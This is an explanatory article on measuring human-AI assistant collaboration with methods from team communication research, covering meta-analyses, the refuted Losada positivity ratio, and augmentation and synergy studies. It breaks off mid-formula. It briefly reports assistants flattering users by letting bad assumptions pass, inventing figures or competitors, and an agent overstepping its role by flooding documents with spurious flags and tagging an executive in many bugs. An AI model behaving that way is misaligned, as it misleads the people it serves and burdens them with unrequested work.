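# Using team communication research to measure human-AI collaboration

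## What team communication research studied, and what changes when the partner is an AI assistant

Team communication research studies how people talk while they work together and how that talk relates to their results. It began in sociology and social psychology in the mid-twentieth century, and aviation specialists, linguists and engineers joined later. Researchers record a group at work and count features of the conversation, such as who spoke, to whom, what kind of remark they made and which facts came up. Most then compare the counts with a measure of the group's performance. Airlines and armed forces have based crew training on the findings.

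Many people now do this kind of work with an AI assistant, a system built on a language model that works with a person through conversation and sometimes acts for long stretches on its own. A person and an assistant on a shared task (a human-assistant pair) usually leave a written record of everything they said to each other, which makes it easy to apply measures developed for human teams. Whether doing so is sound depends on what the original researchers measured and why their findings held. Here, a finding transfers when it holds for human-assistant pairs for the same reason it held for teams.

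### From coding sheets to sensors

In *A Set of Categories for the Analysis of Small Group Interaction* (1950), the Harvard sociologist Robert Bales described an early and influential instrument for studying group communication. An observer sorted every act in a meeting into one of twelve categories and noted who did it and to whom. Six categories covered the task: giving or asking for suggestions, opinions or information. The other six covered reactions, from agreement and joking to open antagonism. If the chairman, as member 1, reminded everyone what they decided last time, the observer wrote "1-0" beside "gives information" to show that member 1 had addressed the whole group. The observer also scored nonverbal behavior, so a member who sighed and inspected a fingernail was recorded as showing tension. A trained observer made 10 to 20 entries a minute.

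By 1950, Bales had collected 22,970 coded acts of communication from groups as different as nursery-school children, married couples and college faculty. Giving opinions made up 30 percent of the acts and giving information 21 percent. The three kinds of question together made up just under 10 percent.

This scheme doesn't record whether the group decided well. *How People Interact in Conferences* (Bales, 1955) describes laboratory sessions in which groups of two to seven people had forty minutes to agree on advice to an administrator. Afterwards, they filled in a questionnaire about who had the best ideas and whom they liked best. The people rated highest for ideas had usually also talked the most. This result is about reputation, since nobody compared the ideas with a right answer.

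Experiments on group decisions added a correct answer against which to judge the group. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied groups whose members each held only part of the relevant facts. In a later experiment, Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They gave every member half of the information and divided the rest among them. They then recorded which facts came up in discussion, and counted a group as successful if it named the correct professor.

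Crew research has a more practical origin. Miscommunication played an important part in the 1994 friendly-fire downing of two US Army helicopters, according to *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory. By then, researchers had been putting airline crews into flight simulators for years, coding the cockpit recordings and counting the errors. Military studies use the same method. In *Speech acts, communication problems, and fighter pilot team performance*, ten Swedish pilots and four fighter controllers took part in simulated air combat. The researchers sorted the participants' speech into seven kinds of speech act and five kinds of communication problem, and measured success by how critical situations and whole missions ended.

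From the 1960s onward, conversation analysts transcribed ordinary talk, including its pauses and overlaps, to study how speakers take turns and sort out misunderstandings as they go. Their evidence was what the speakers themselves did next in the conversation, and they mostly had no performance score and did not want one. By contrast, engineers in the 2000s had office workers wear sensor badges that logged who spoke, when and for how long, usually without recording the words. They compared these logs with productivity figures or a group's score on test tasks.

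In team communication research, "better performance" has meant a correct choice, a flight with few errors, a high productivity figure or colleagues' good opinion. Anyone who borrows a finding from this research has to check which of these the study measured.

### Processes, outcomes and correlations

For example, managers at a heat pump company might ask an analyst for a report on the Polish market that covers its size, the competitors, and whether the company should enter. The analyst prepares it with an assistant that can search the web and read the company's sales files. The analyst knows things that are in no file, for instance that a large Polish distributor told a colleague by phone that it is about to drop a rival brand. After processing several hundred pages of trade statistics and competitors' accounts, the assistant has access to facts the analyst has never seen.

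Researchers commonly describe a case like this with the input-process-outcome model, which Baker and colleagues trace to work of the 1970s and 1980s. Inputs are what the parties bring, such as the analyst's experience, the assistant's abilities and the files. Processes are what they do together, such as briefing, asking and correcting. Outcomes are the results, including the accuracy of the report, the hours it took and what the analyst now knows about Poland. A process measure describes the middle stage, for example by counting the questions the assistant asks before it starts drafting. An outcome measure describes the result, for example the share of figures in the report that an independent checker can confirm. A collaboration can easily score well on one and badly on the other, as when a courteous, attentive conversation ends in a market estimate that is wrong by a factor of three.

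Baker and colleagues list several weaknesses of the model. It leaves out states such as trust, which grow out of the work but aren't actions. It also runs only once and in a straight line, while in practice results feed back into later work. For example, an analyst who catches an invented figure on Monday will brief the assistant differently on Tuesday. In 2001, Marks and colleagues proposed treating teamwork as a series of short episodes, each passing its outputs on to the next. In 2005, Ilgen and colleagues widened "processes" to "mediators" to include states like trust, and explicitly drew the loop back to the inputs. The short episode is a convenient unit for a human-assistant pair, since a request, the work that follows and the analyst's verdict on it naturally form one.

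Researchers mostly use a correlation, written r, to express how closely a process measure and an outcome measure go together. It ranges from −1 to +1, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. Suppose 200 analysts each write a report with an assistant, and the number of questions the assistant asks correlates with the report's grade at r = 0.30. Reports then tend to be better when the assistant asks more questions, but with many exceptions. The square of r is 0.09, so the question count accounts for 9 percent of the variation in grades. The correlation also doesn't establish that the questions helped, because careful analysts may both give the assistant more chances to ask questions and catch more mistakes.

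Unreliable measurement generally pulls a correlation toward zero. If two graders often disagree about the same report, part of every grade is noise, and no measure of the conversation can predict noise. Researchers who pool many studies often adjust for this and report a corrected correlation, ρ. In its simplest form the adjustment is

ρ = r̄ / √(r_xx × r_yy)

where r̄ is the average correlation across the studies, r_xx the reliability of the communication measure and r_yy the reliability of the performance measure, with 1 meaning no random error. An average of 0.30 with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70 gives 0.30 / √0.56, or about 0.40. The corrected figure is an estimate of what researchers would see with perfect instruments. Someone who evaluates assistants with ordinary graders should expect something nearer the 0.30.

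### How a human-assistant pair differs from a team

People in conversation take turns by rules that Sacks and colleagues described in 1974 and Baker and colleagues summarize. At each point where a turn could end, the speaker may choose who goes next. If the speaker doesn't choose, anyone may start, and if nobody does, the speaker may continue. An ordinary chat window removes nearly all of these options. The analyst's message always hands the turn to the assistant, which always replies and then stops until the analyst writes again. Fourteen messages therefore get fourteen replies, and the counts are equal because of how the software works.

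In other interfaces, an agent can post without being asked. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied one such agent, which took part in the group chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company. Over five months the deployment produced more than 41,000 turns. The evidence comes from interviews with 17 users picked for their differing attitudes, so the reported incidents show what can happen but give little indication of how often it does.

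Several of those incidents concern how little effort an assistant needs to produce text. A colleague who writes a long memo has spent an afternoon on it, so readers can take its length as a rough sign that the matter is important. An assistant produces the same memo in seconds, and nearly all the work falls to the reader. One participant told Qadri and colleagues that developers arrived in the morning to a pile of notifications because the agent had commented all over a document, flagging differences between versions as errors. In another team, the agent turned loose brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. It tagged a vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs. Counts of words or messages were informative in Bales's groups partly because all the speakers shared the same forty minutes, but the assistant in the analyst's transcript has no such limit on how much it writes.

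Authority is also unequal. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classified 54 experiments, 34 of them with one human and one AI. People had a managing role in 20 studies and the AI in 2, while the AI had an advising role in 32 and people in 4. In the largest cluster, 18 studies, an AI typically makes a recommendation and the human alone decides. Many of these experiments used games or image classification, which are unlike writing a market report, but the analyst and the assistant divide roles in a similar way. Bales's laboratory groups had to work out their own hierarchy, whereas the analyst and the assistant start with one, and management will hold the analyst responsible if the market estimate is wrong. The gap between all-human teams and work with an assistant is larger than the gap between types of human-AI team, and Hughes and Habli doubt that lessons carry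 over even between those types. In their example, what researchers learn about shared leadership from a human and an AI playing a football video game is unlikely to apply where one side always makes the final decision.

A junior colleague may also keep quiet about the boss's mistake for fear of the consequences. The assistant has no promotion or office standing to lose. "It can't reject you", one of the interviewees said of the Google agent, contrasting it with human colleagues. If the assistant lets a bad assumption pass, the cause is something else, perhaps training that rewards agreeable answers, its instructions, or a fact it never had. The people working with it still have their own standing to protect. Another participant in Qadri and colleagues' study described the agent breaking into a lively debate to propose a meeting when the colleagues were content to go on in the chat. Such a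 proposal puts people in the awkward position of turning down a meeting with each other that neither had wanted.

People who work together for months also learn who knows what, so they need fewer words. What an assistant retains from earlier work depends on what its developers store and feed back to it, which may be nothing, a page of notes, or a searchable archive. The Google developers kept private conversations with the agent out of the group chat's context. This protected confidences but prevented the agent from acting in the group on what a member had told it privately, which a good project manager would do. The agent had access to old files but cited outdated notes as though they were still in force. Similarly, the analyst's assistant may be able to quote any line of last year's Polish report but have no record of the meeting where management rejected it.

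Lastly, much of the work may now happen between messages. The analyst sends a brief at nine and finds a finished draft at two. In between, the assistant has run searches, dropped some sources and chosen a definition of "the market", but the conversation has only two turns. Crew researchers could learn a great deal from a voice recording because the crew talked while they flew. Here most of the process is recorded in logs of searches and file edits, so an evaluator who codes only the chat will miss it.

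### Tool or teammate

These differences contribute to a long-running argument over what to call such systems. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the positions, presents the case for "tool", made most prominently by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. The argument is that calling systems teammates plays down human responsibility and creativity, and encourages designers to imitate people when they could use what computers do differently. The review describes this as a minority view and notes that critics object to the use cases supporters choose to illustrate it.

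Some evidence suggests that the label itself has effects. Flathmann, McNeese and Sengupta had 778 people work with a commercial language model, presented to some as a tool and to others as a teammate. The "teammate" group trusted it more and wrote to it more warmly. But trust and warmth don't measure the quality of the work, and higher trust is a benefit only where the model is trustworthy. *What's in a Name?* (2026) argues more generally that the word "teammate" is used more widely than the evidence supports. Users also disagree about the label. In Qadri and colleagues' interviews, one person insisted that teammates are human and the agent was not, while another team had given the same agent a name and female pronouns.

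A paper by ten researchers at BritCHI 2026, a conference held in London in November, argues that the dispute conflates three questions that can have different answers, according to *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from RC Trust, the German research center where two of the ten work. The functional question is what the system does and how independently. The normative question is what role it should have and who stays accountable. The experiential question is how people perceive and treat it. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment, but the distinction fits the market report well. The assistant does much of what a junior analyst would do but carries none of the responsibility, and the analyst working with it may or may not come to think of it as a colleague. The functional answer usually matters most in deciding whether a finding transfers. For example, a finding that subordinates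 hold back in front of a superior transfers only if the subordinate has something to lose, regardless of what the company calls its assistant.

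## How strong the evidence from human teams is, and how to judge whether a finding transfers

The broadest summary of the human evidence is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues (2018), in *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?*, collected articles and dissertations through 2016 that reported a correlation between a team's communication and its performance. Their 150 studies covered 9,702 teams with about five members on average, including student groups in laboratories, surgical teams, and research and development teams.

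### What the 150 studies add up to

Communication and performance correlated at 0.27 on average, or ρ = 0.31 after correction for unreliable measurement. Squaring these figures shows that communication accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in performance, or just under 10 percent after correction. Most of the difference between good and bad teams therefore comes from other factors, such as how able the members are.

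The correlation also varies widely around the average. Marlow and colleagues estimate that the middle 80 percent of true correlations, across different settings and measures, run from 0.03 to 0.59. At the bottom of that range communication is practically unrelated to performance, and at the top it accounts for about a third of the variation in performance. The correlation in a new setting could be anywhere in that range, so the average may not apply there.

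Part of the spread comes from what the researchers measured. Communication quality (how clear and effective the exchange is) correlated with performance at ρ = 0.36 in 78 studies, while frequency (how much communication there is) correlated at 0.19 in 51 studies. Quality therefore accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in performance, and frequency for about 4 percent. Marlow and colleagues also sorted the measures into eight narrower kinds, whose correlations with performance differ even more.

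| Kind of measure | What researchers record | Studies | r | ρ | Variation explained (r² to ρ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information elaboration | How thoroughly members discuss and use what others contribute | 11 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 18–27% |
| Knowledge sharing | How far members pass on their expertise | 12 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 14–19% |
| Openness | How easy members find it to talk to each other | 7 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 7–10% |
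| General information sharing | How well members keep each other informed | 14 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 7–9% |
| Unique, common or critical information | How often particular facts come up | 15 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 4–5% |
| Content analysis | How many remarks fall into each category of a coding scheme | 13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 3–4% |
| Self-reported frequency | How often members think they met or talked | 21 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 2–3% |
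| Objective frequency | The number of emails or other messages | 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 2% |

Each row includes so few studies that the order in the middle of the table is only approximate. But information elaboration and knowledge sharing, at the top, both had significantly stronger relationships with performance than either measure of frequency, at the bottom.

The printed confidence intervals for the overall result and for information elaboration fit the uncorrected correlations, although the notes to the table label them as intervals for ρ. The overall interval runs from 0.23 to 0.30, which includes the uncorrected correlation of 0.27 but not the corrected estimate of 0.31. For information elaboration, the interval runs from 0.36 to 0.51, which includes the uncorrected 0.43 but not the corrected 0.52. Anyone who quotes these intervals should put them next to the uncorrected figures.

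### Why the easiest counts predict least

Objective frequency, which a short script can measure by counting the messages in a saved chat, is the weakest of the eight measures. One reason is that it gives every message the same weight. In the heat pump example, "thanks, looks fine" from the analyst would count as much as "a large distributor is about to drop a rival brand". Marlow and colleagues suggest that a high volume of talk also brings in irrelevant material, which distracts people. And practised teams sometimes do well while saying very little, because everyone already knows what to do.

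Content analysis takes much more work, since someone has to read the transcript and sort every remark, yet its average correlation is only 0.20. This may be partly because Marlow and colleagues combined the correlations when a study reported several for the same teams. If a coding scheme counted both contingency planning and irrelevant chatter, the combined figure would mix a category that probably helps with one that probably doesn't. Results also varied widely between studies. Brannick, Roach and Salas (1993) found −0.26 in 52 teams, while Chapelain, Morineau and Gautier (2015) found 0.45 in 26. The average therefore gives little guidance on any single category, and a well-chosen one could have a much higher correlation.

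The strongest measures require judging whether people understood and used what they heard. One questionnaire on information elaboration asks members whether they "tried to use all available information". This is close to asking whether the team worked well, which may account for some of the high correlation. Scoring is also hard to automate. For the market report, an evaluator would have to read both the chat and the report to check whether the news about the distributor changed the sales forecast.

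Few studies measured both the quality and the amount of communication in the same teams, and their results conflict. In 39 teams that Gorman and Cooke studied in 2011, quality correlated with performance at 0.57 and amount at −0.19. In 25 teams that Burke studied in 2007, quality correlated with performance at 0.19 and amount at 0.38. Marlow and colleagues had too little data to test whether quality and amount interact, or whether performance peaks at some intermediate amount of communication, a pattern that a linear correlation can miss.

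Fully virtual teams, which communicated only through electronic tools, mostly email and chat, are the closest comparison to work with an assistant. Their correlation was ρ = 0.10, compared with 0.32 for teams that met face to face and 0.29 for teams that did both. The lower limit of the interval for virtual teams is 0.02 in the article's text and −0.02 in its table. The table is probably right, because an interval from −0.02 to 0.19 is centered on the uncorrected correlation of 0.08, and the other intervals are also centered on their uncorrected correlations. In that case, the 14 studies of virtual teams are compatible with no relationship. The proposed explanations for the weaker correlation apply only partly to assistants. Text removes nods and tone of voice with an assistant as it does with a colleague, but people seldom have to wait half a day for an assistant's reply.

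The search ended years before assistants of this kind came into general use, so none of the 9,702 teams included one. Two newer meta-analyses cover related processes, but neither replaces the 2018 estimates for communication. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025) updates the evidence on conflict and team performance. *A Contingency Framework for the Performance Consequences of Team Boundary Management* (Leicht-Deobald, Backmann and colleagues, 2025) pools thirty years of research on how teams manage relations with outsiders, and finds that this works better when formal leaders do it than when ordinary members do.

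### Other explanations for the correlations

In these studies, performance may have affected communication rather than the other way round. A team ahead of schedule has time to explain things properly, while a team in trouble sends many short, worried messages. If this happens often, it raises the correlation between communication quality and performance and lowers the correlation between communication frequency and performance, which could account for part of the gap between them.

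Some third factor, such as the members' ability, may also drive both communication and performance. The same problem arises when an evaluator compares several assistants. A more capable model may ask better questions and also make fewer mistakes with trade statistics. Across models, good questions would then correlate with accurate reports even if nobody used the answers.

Knowing the result may also bias raters. Members who have just heard that their project succeeded may remember their meetings as open and productive. Marlow and colleagues checked for this by comparing sources of communication ratings. The correlation with performance was ρ = 0.32 when members rated their own communication (94 studies), 0.29 when an outside observer rated it (43 studies), and 0.23 when software did (6 studies). The differences were not significant, which counts against the idea that biased self-ratings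 produced the whole relationship. Some bias could remain, since an observer can usually see how the team is doing, and the six automated studies covered only 273 teams. Stronger evidence comes from 53 studies in which a computer or another automatic system scored the performance, where the correlation was still 0.27.

Experiments that assign a communication behavior at random avoid these problems. They are much easier to run with an assistant than with people, because a developer can change the assistant's instructions.

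### A precise ratio with no basis

In the 1990s Marcial Losada ran a laboratory at the computer services company EDS, where observers behind one-way mirrors coded the meetings of 60 business teams. They classified remarks as positive or negative, as about others or the speaker's own side, and as inquiry (asking) or advocacy (arguing for a position). Losada also divided the teams into high, medium and low performers on business indicators. The results became popular. Daniel Coyle wrote in *The Learnable Art of Group Chemistry* that the ratio of questions to advocacy in the best teams was 1.6 times that of the medium teams and 21 times that of the worst. "Ask more, assert less" would be a convenient rule for designing an assistant, and a program could easily compute the ratio.

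The ratio of positive to negative remarks spread even more widely. In 2005 Losada and the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson claimed that individuals, couples and groups of any size flourish when this ratio is between 2.9013 and 11.6346. Gallup's *Big Impact Small Interactions* repeated the idea as workplace advice, setting a minimum of 3 to 1 and warning that things can get worse above 13 to 1.

Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, traced where 2.9013 came from. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had published three equations as a simplified model of a fluid that moves because of differences in temperature:

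dX/dt = σ(Y − X),  dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ,  dZ/dt = XY − bZ

Losada used the same equations for meetings. X stood for inquiry against advocacy, Y for others against self, and Z for "emotional space". In the fluid model, r measures roughly how strongly the fluid tends to circulate. Losada replaced it with the number of "connections" between team members, meaning statistically significant links between their patterns of talk. High-performing teams averaged 32 connections, medium performers 22 and low performers 18. Losada kept the fluid model's values for σ and b, which were 10 and 8/3.

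With those values the steady flow in the model becomes unstable, and motion turns chaotic, once r passes σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1), or about 24.74. Fredrickson and Losada equated chaotic motion with flourishing. To turn connections into a ratio of positive to negative remarks, they used a formula from a 2004 paper by Losada and Emily Heaphy:

positive/negative = (connections − 16 − 1) / b

The 16 is a starting value from Losada's computer simulation. Inserting 24.7368 gives 7.7368 × 0.375, which is 2.9013.

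Almost every step fails. Losada presented no data showing that the three quantities change smoothly over time, as the equations require, and gave no reason why these equations should describe a meeting. The starting value doesn't affect where the chaotic system ends up, so it has no place in the formula. An earlier researcher chose σ = 10 because it was convenient for illustrating fluid flow. Brown and colleagues point out that σ = 16 produces a very similar picture but changes the magic ratio to 4.17. The 2004 paper reported a close match between the formula and the observed ratios (for example, 5.625 against 5.614 for the best teams), but that match is a straight line through three points, with a slope and an offset that nobody had justified.

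The formula also fails for smaller groups. Losada never defined a connection properly. If it is a link from one member to another, as Brown and colleagues tentatively infer, a team of eight can have up to 56 connections and a human-assistant pair at most two. With two connections, the formula would give an impossible ratio of about −5.6 positive remarks for every negative one.

The journal withdrew the mathematical part of the 2005 paper, which by then had 360 citations (Retraction Watch, *Fredrickson-Losada “positivity ratio” paper partially withdrawn*). The 2004 paper on business teams later received an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers (Retraction Watch, *“Positivity ratio” research now subject to an expression of concern*). Fredrickson accepted that the modeling was questionable but maintained that higher ratios go with better outcomes. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014)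 replied that there was still no evidence of a tipping point.

Neither side disputed that a friendlier tone often accompanies better results, and research on workplace teams gives this some support. *Understanding Positivity Within Dynamic Team Interactions* (Lehmann-Willenbrock, Chiu and colleagues) coded 43,139 utterances from meetings of 43 teams in two organizations. Teams that made more positive remarks received better performance ratings from their managers. This is a correlation with the usual weaknesses (managers may simply like cheerful teams), and it doesn't provide a target level of positivity.

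The figures for questions and advocacy don't depend on the fluid equations, so the refutation doesn't settle whether Losada's best teams asked more questions. But the figures come from the same poorly documented observations. Losada didn't explain whether observers coded each remark on all three dimensions or just one, and gave no basic description of the participants. A developer who tuned an assistant to Losada's inquiry ratio would be relying on averages that nobody can check.

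### Four questions for a transfer

A finding can be sound for human teams and still be useless for human-assistant pairs. Four questions help to sort this out before anyone builds a measure on it:

1. Does the measure vary between human-assistant pairs?
2. Does the mechanism that explained the finding exist there?
3. Is the outcome the same?
4. Has anyone checked?

A measure that is the same in every pair, such as the split of turns in a plain chat window, can't predict which pairs do well. A measure can also vary for reasons that have little to do with collaboration. If one company's assistant writes replies twice as long as another's because its developers prefer longer replies, comparing word counts mostly compares the developers' preferences.

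The mechanism is harder to judge, because researchers often report a correlation and only suggest an explanation. Marlow and colleagues, for example, found that communication is more strongly related to performance in teams that have worked together for longer. They suggest that members learn who knows what and so direct their questions better. Giving an assistant a memory file doesn't by itself establish that this happens between the assistant and the analyst, because the analyst may not know what is in the file, or the assistant may fail to look there at the right moment. To show that the mechanism exists, an evaluator would have to observe the pair using it, for example by checking whether the analyst stops repeating background that the assistant already has, and whether the reports stay accurate.

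If the mechanism is missing, a correlation may still appear in human-assistant pairs. It would be a new finding that needs its own explanation, and the human studies would not be evidence for it.

Even the studies within the meta-analysis measured different outcomes. General task performance, such as the score in a simulation, was the outcome in 119 studies, while only 18 measured the accuracy of decisions and 8 measured creative work. The average correlations were fairly similar, at 0.32 for task performance, 0.37 for decision accuracy and 0.23 for creative work, but the last is based on few teams and has a wide margin of error. None of these outcomes is the same as what the analyst learned about Poland, which a company might care about as much as the report.

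Checking means studying people who work with an assistant and measuring both the behavior and the result. Experiments in which people only imagine an assistant, or rate how helpful one seems, don't count. If nobody has checked, a finding that does well on the other three questions is a reasonable hypothesis, which an evaluator can label as a hypothesis in the write-up and test.

### Message frequency as a worked case

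Suppose the heat pump company wants to know whether more back-and-forth with the assistant is a good sign. The evidence from human teams is weak even before we ask whether it transfers, because the number of messages explains about 2 percent of the variation in team performance.

Message totals do vary, since one analyst may send a single brief and another forty messages. In a plain chat, though, the total depends only on how often the analyst wrote. With an agent that can post on its own, like the one at the technology company described earlier, it also depends on how the developers configured the agent, so comparing totals between the two kinds of system would be meaningless.

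The finding fails to transfer because the mechanism behind it is different with an assistant. In one of the human studies, researchers counted the emails that teammates sent to a shared list. Each email took someone a few minutes and might contain something only the sender knew. An extra exchange with an assistant can mean several different things. One analyst sends thirty messages because the assistant keeps including air conditioners in "the market". Another sends thirty because new facts keep arriving from the Warsaw office. A third sends two and accepts a draft with an invented competitor in it. Counting messages doesn't distinguish the first two cases, and it makes the third look efficient.

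How message count relates to the outcome depends on which outcome the company measures. If it measures hours spent, more messages will nearly always go with a worse result because reading and writing them takes time, so that correlation isn't evidence about collaboration. If it measures the accuracy of the report, more messages could go with a better or a worse result.

WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, from November 2026, offers some indirect evidence. It reports an MIT study of how people use advice from an AI, as when a real estate agent consults one about house prices. The advice can make people's decisions less accurate if they don't realize that the AI is telling them something they already know. In the Polish case, the analyst might have read in a trade newsletter that the market grew 8 percent. If the assistant then reports 8 percent from the same newsletter,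 the analyst may take this as independent confirmation and become too sure of the figure. More messages of that kind would do harm. But the study concerns redundant content, so it doesn't settle whether pairs that exchange more messages write better or worse reports.

The company should therefore not treat a high or a low message count as a sign of good collaboration. It can still log the count, which takes no extra work and gives a rough idea of how much of the analyst's attention the task required. To learn more, someone would have to sort the messages by purpose, at least separating those where the analyst adds a fact from those where the analyst corrects a mistake.

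## Choosing the outcome that a communication measure should predict

Whether more messages are a good sign depends on what the heat pump company counts as a good result, and the same is true of every other measure of conversation. A count of questions, for example, is useful only if it predicts or explains a result that people care about, so evaluators have to choose that result first. If they start from the transcripts instead, they can count dozens of features, and if they test those against enough outcomes, they will find a few correlations that arose by chance.

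### Augmentation and synergy

A result also needs a baseline. Suppose a checker grades Polish market reports from 0 to 100. Analysts working alone average 60, the assistant working alone averages 75, and analysts working with the assistant average 70. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two ways of judging such a case, which come down to these differences:

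augmentation = together − person alone

synergy = together − max(person alone, AI alone)

Augmentation here is 70 − 60 = +10, and synergy is 70 − 75 = −5. The assistant improved the analysts' work, but the assistant alone would have produced better reports. If an analyst must be responsible for every report, using the assistant alone isn't an option, so augmentation is the more relevant figure.

"AI alone" needs a definition when the AI is an assistant, because someone has to write its instructions. One workable rule is to give it the manager's original request and the company's files, allow no further human input, and grade the output. If the evaluator writes a polished prompt for this condition while the analysts write their own, the comparison partly measures the evaluator's prompting.

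The baseline also affects which conversations look good. Suppose the assistant scores 75 alone, a novice scores 40 alone and 70 with it, and a veteran scores 72 alone and 80 with it. The novice has the larger augmentation (+30 against +8), but only the veteran achieves synergy (+5 against −5). When everyone uses the same assistant and it beats each of them alone, synergy is the joint score minus a constant, so any conversation measure correlates equally with both. Augmentation instead subtracts each person's solo score, and weak performers have more room to gain. A measure that predicts augmentation may therefore only reflect who is a novice, and the evaluator should check whether it still works among people with similar solo scores.

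### The 2024 verdict and the reanalysis

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three scores. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, which yielded 370 comparisons. They put the comparisons on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

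On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. There was no synergy, because they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The augmentation figure may be too high, because the pattern of results suggests that journals were more likely to publish gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such sign of publication bias in the synergy results.

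The average also includes two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Cabrera, Perer and Hong found both patterns in an experiment that used the same design for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in each. People scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI when classifying photographs of birds. They scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI when spotting fake hotel reviews. The hotel task had the larger augmentation (+14 points against +9) but negative synergy (−4 against +9). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

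About 85 percent of the comparisons came from tasks where people chose among fixed options, and synergy in those tasks was −0.27. Synergy was +0.19 in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. The estimate for creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Writing a market report is closer to a creation task. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the negative result applies mostly to people deciding whether to take advice.

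Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reexamined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin led the work, which appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in October 2026. The researchers argue that the verdict was too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. In the typical study, participants had one session with no practice, worked through about 30 cases and never found out which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions that gave this feedback.

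The researchers coded every study for features that help people learn, then used a Bayesian meta-regression to relate those features to synergy.

| Conditions | Comparisons | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

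Only the estimate for explanations without feedback is clearly different from zero, and it is negative. Among conditions with explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback than without it, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right.

This is evidence more of a gap in the older research than of synergy. No study varied feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may differ in other ways, although the direction of the result held when the researchers added each of the earlier meta-analysis's moderators in turn. Most studies reported one average for the whole session, so the comparison also doesn't track participants over time. In three studies with case-by-case data, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI, but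 only when they had informative signals to learn from. Whether any of this applies to language models is an open question, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026).

An evaluator can still act on the criticism with little effort by letting people practise, telling them how they did, and scoring later tasks separately from early ones. Such feedback is scarce in the heat pump case, because the company may not know for a year whether the Polish forecast was right. However, a checker could tell the analyst within a day which figures were wrong.

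### A field experiment at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant on work closer to the market report. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day in an online workshop developing product ideas for real needs in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone without AI (154 people), alone with AI (155), in pairs without AI (115 pairs) or in pairs with AI (126 pairs). Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. The AI was a chat tool built on GPT-4, and participants who had it got an hour's training. Experts who didn't know the conditions rated each proposal from 1 to 10.

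Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, people working alone with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Adding AI to a pair raised the score by about 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. An earlier version of the article also reported that people working alone with AI spent 16.4 percent less time on the task than people working alone without it, and pairs with AI 12.7 percent less. The main text of the published version omits this comparison.

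The tool also changed how much the proposals reflected their writers' expertise. The experts rated how technical each proposal was. Among people working alone without AI, researchers tended to write technical proposals and commercial staff tended to write market-oriented ones. With AI, the difference between the two groups disappeared. Staff who didn't usually develop products gained 0.32 standard deviations from working alone with the tool, but only 0.02 from working in a pair without AI.

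Other outcomes from the same day look less favorable. Everyone wrote five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 percent in the conditions with AI. The ideas in the AI conditions were better overall, so the chosen ones were still better on average. But an evaluator who had used how well people chose among their ideas as the outcome would have reported that the tool did harm.

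*The Cybernetic Teammate* has no condition in which the AI worked alone, so its results are about augmentation. Many participants submitted proposals in which more than three quarters of the sentences came from the AI. The AI alone might have scored as well, or the participants' choices and prompts might have raised the scores, and this design can't distinguish the two. The experiment also covers only one company, one day and one model from 2024, and most partners were unfamiliar with each other.

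### Ability with AI as a separate skill

A correlation between a conversation measure and the quality of reports may only mean that able analysts both converse and write well. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, address this by estimating people's ability to work alone separately from their ability to work with AI. They reused data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chat assistant, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, chosen at random.

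The model gives the log-odds of a correct answer, where 0 corresponds to a 50 percent chance:

alone: θ − β

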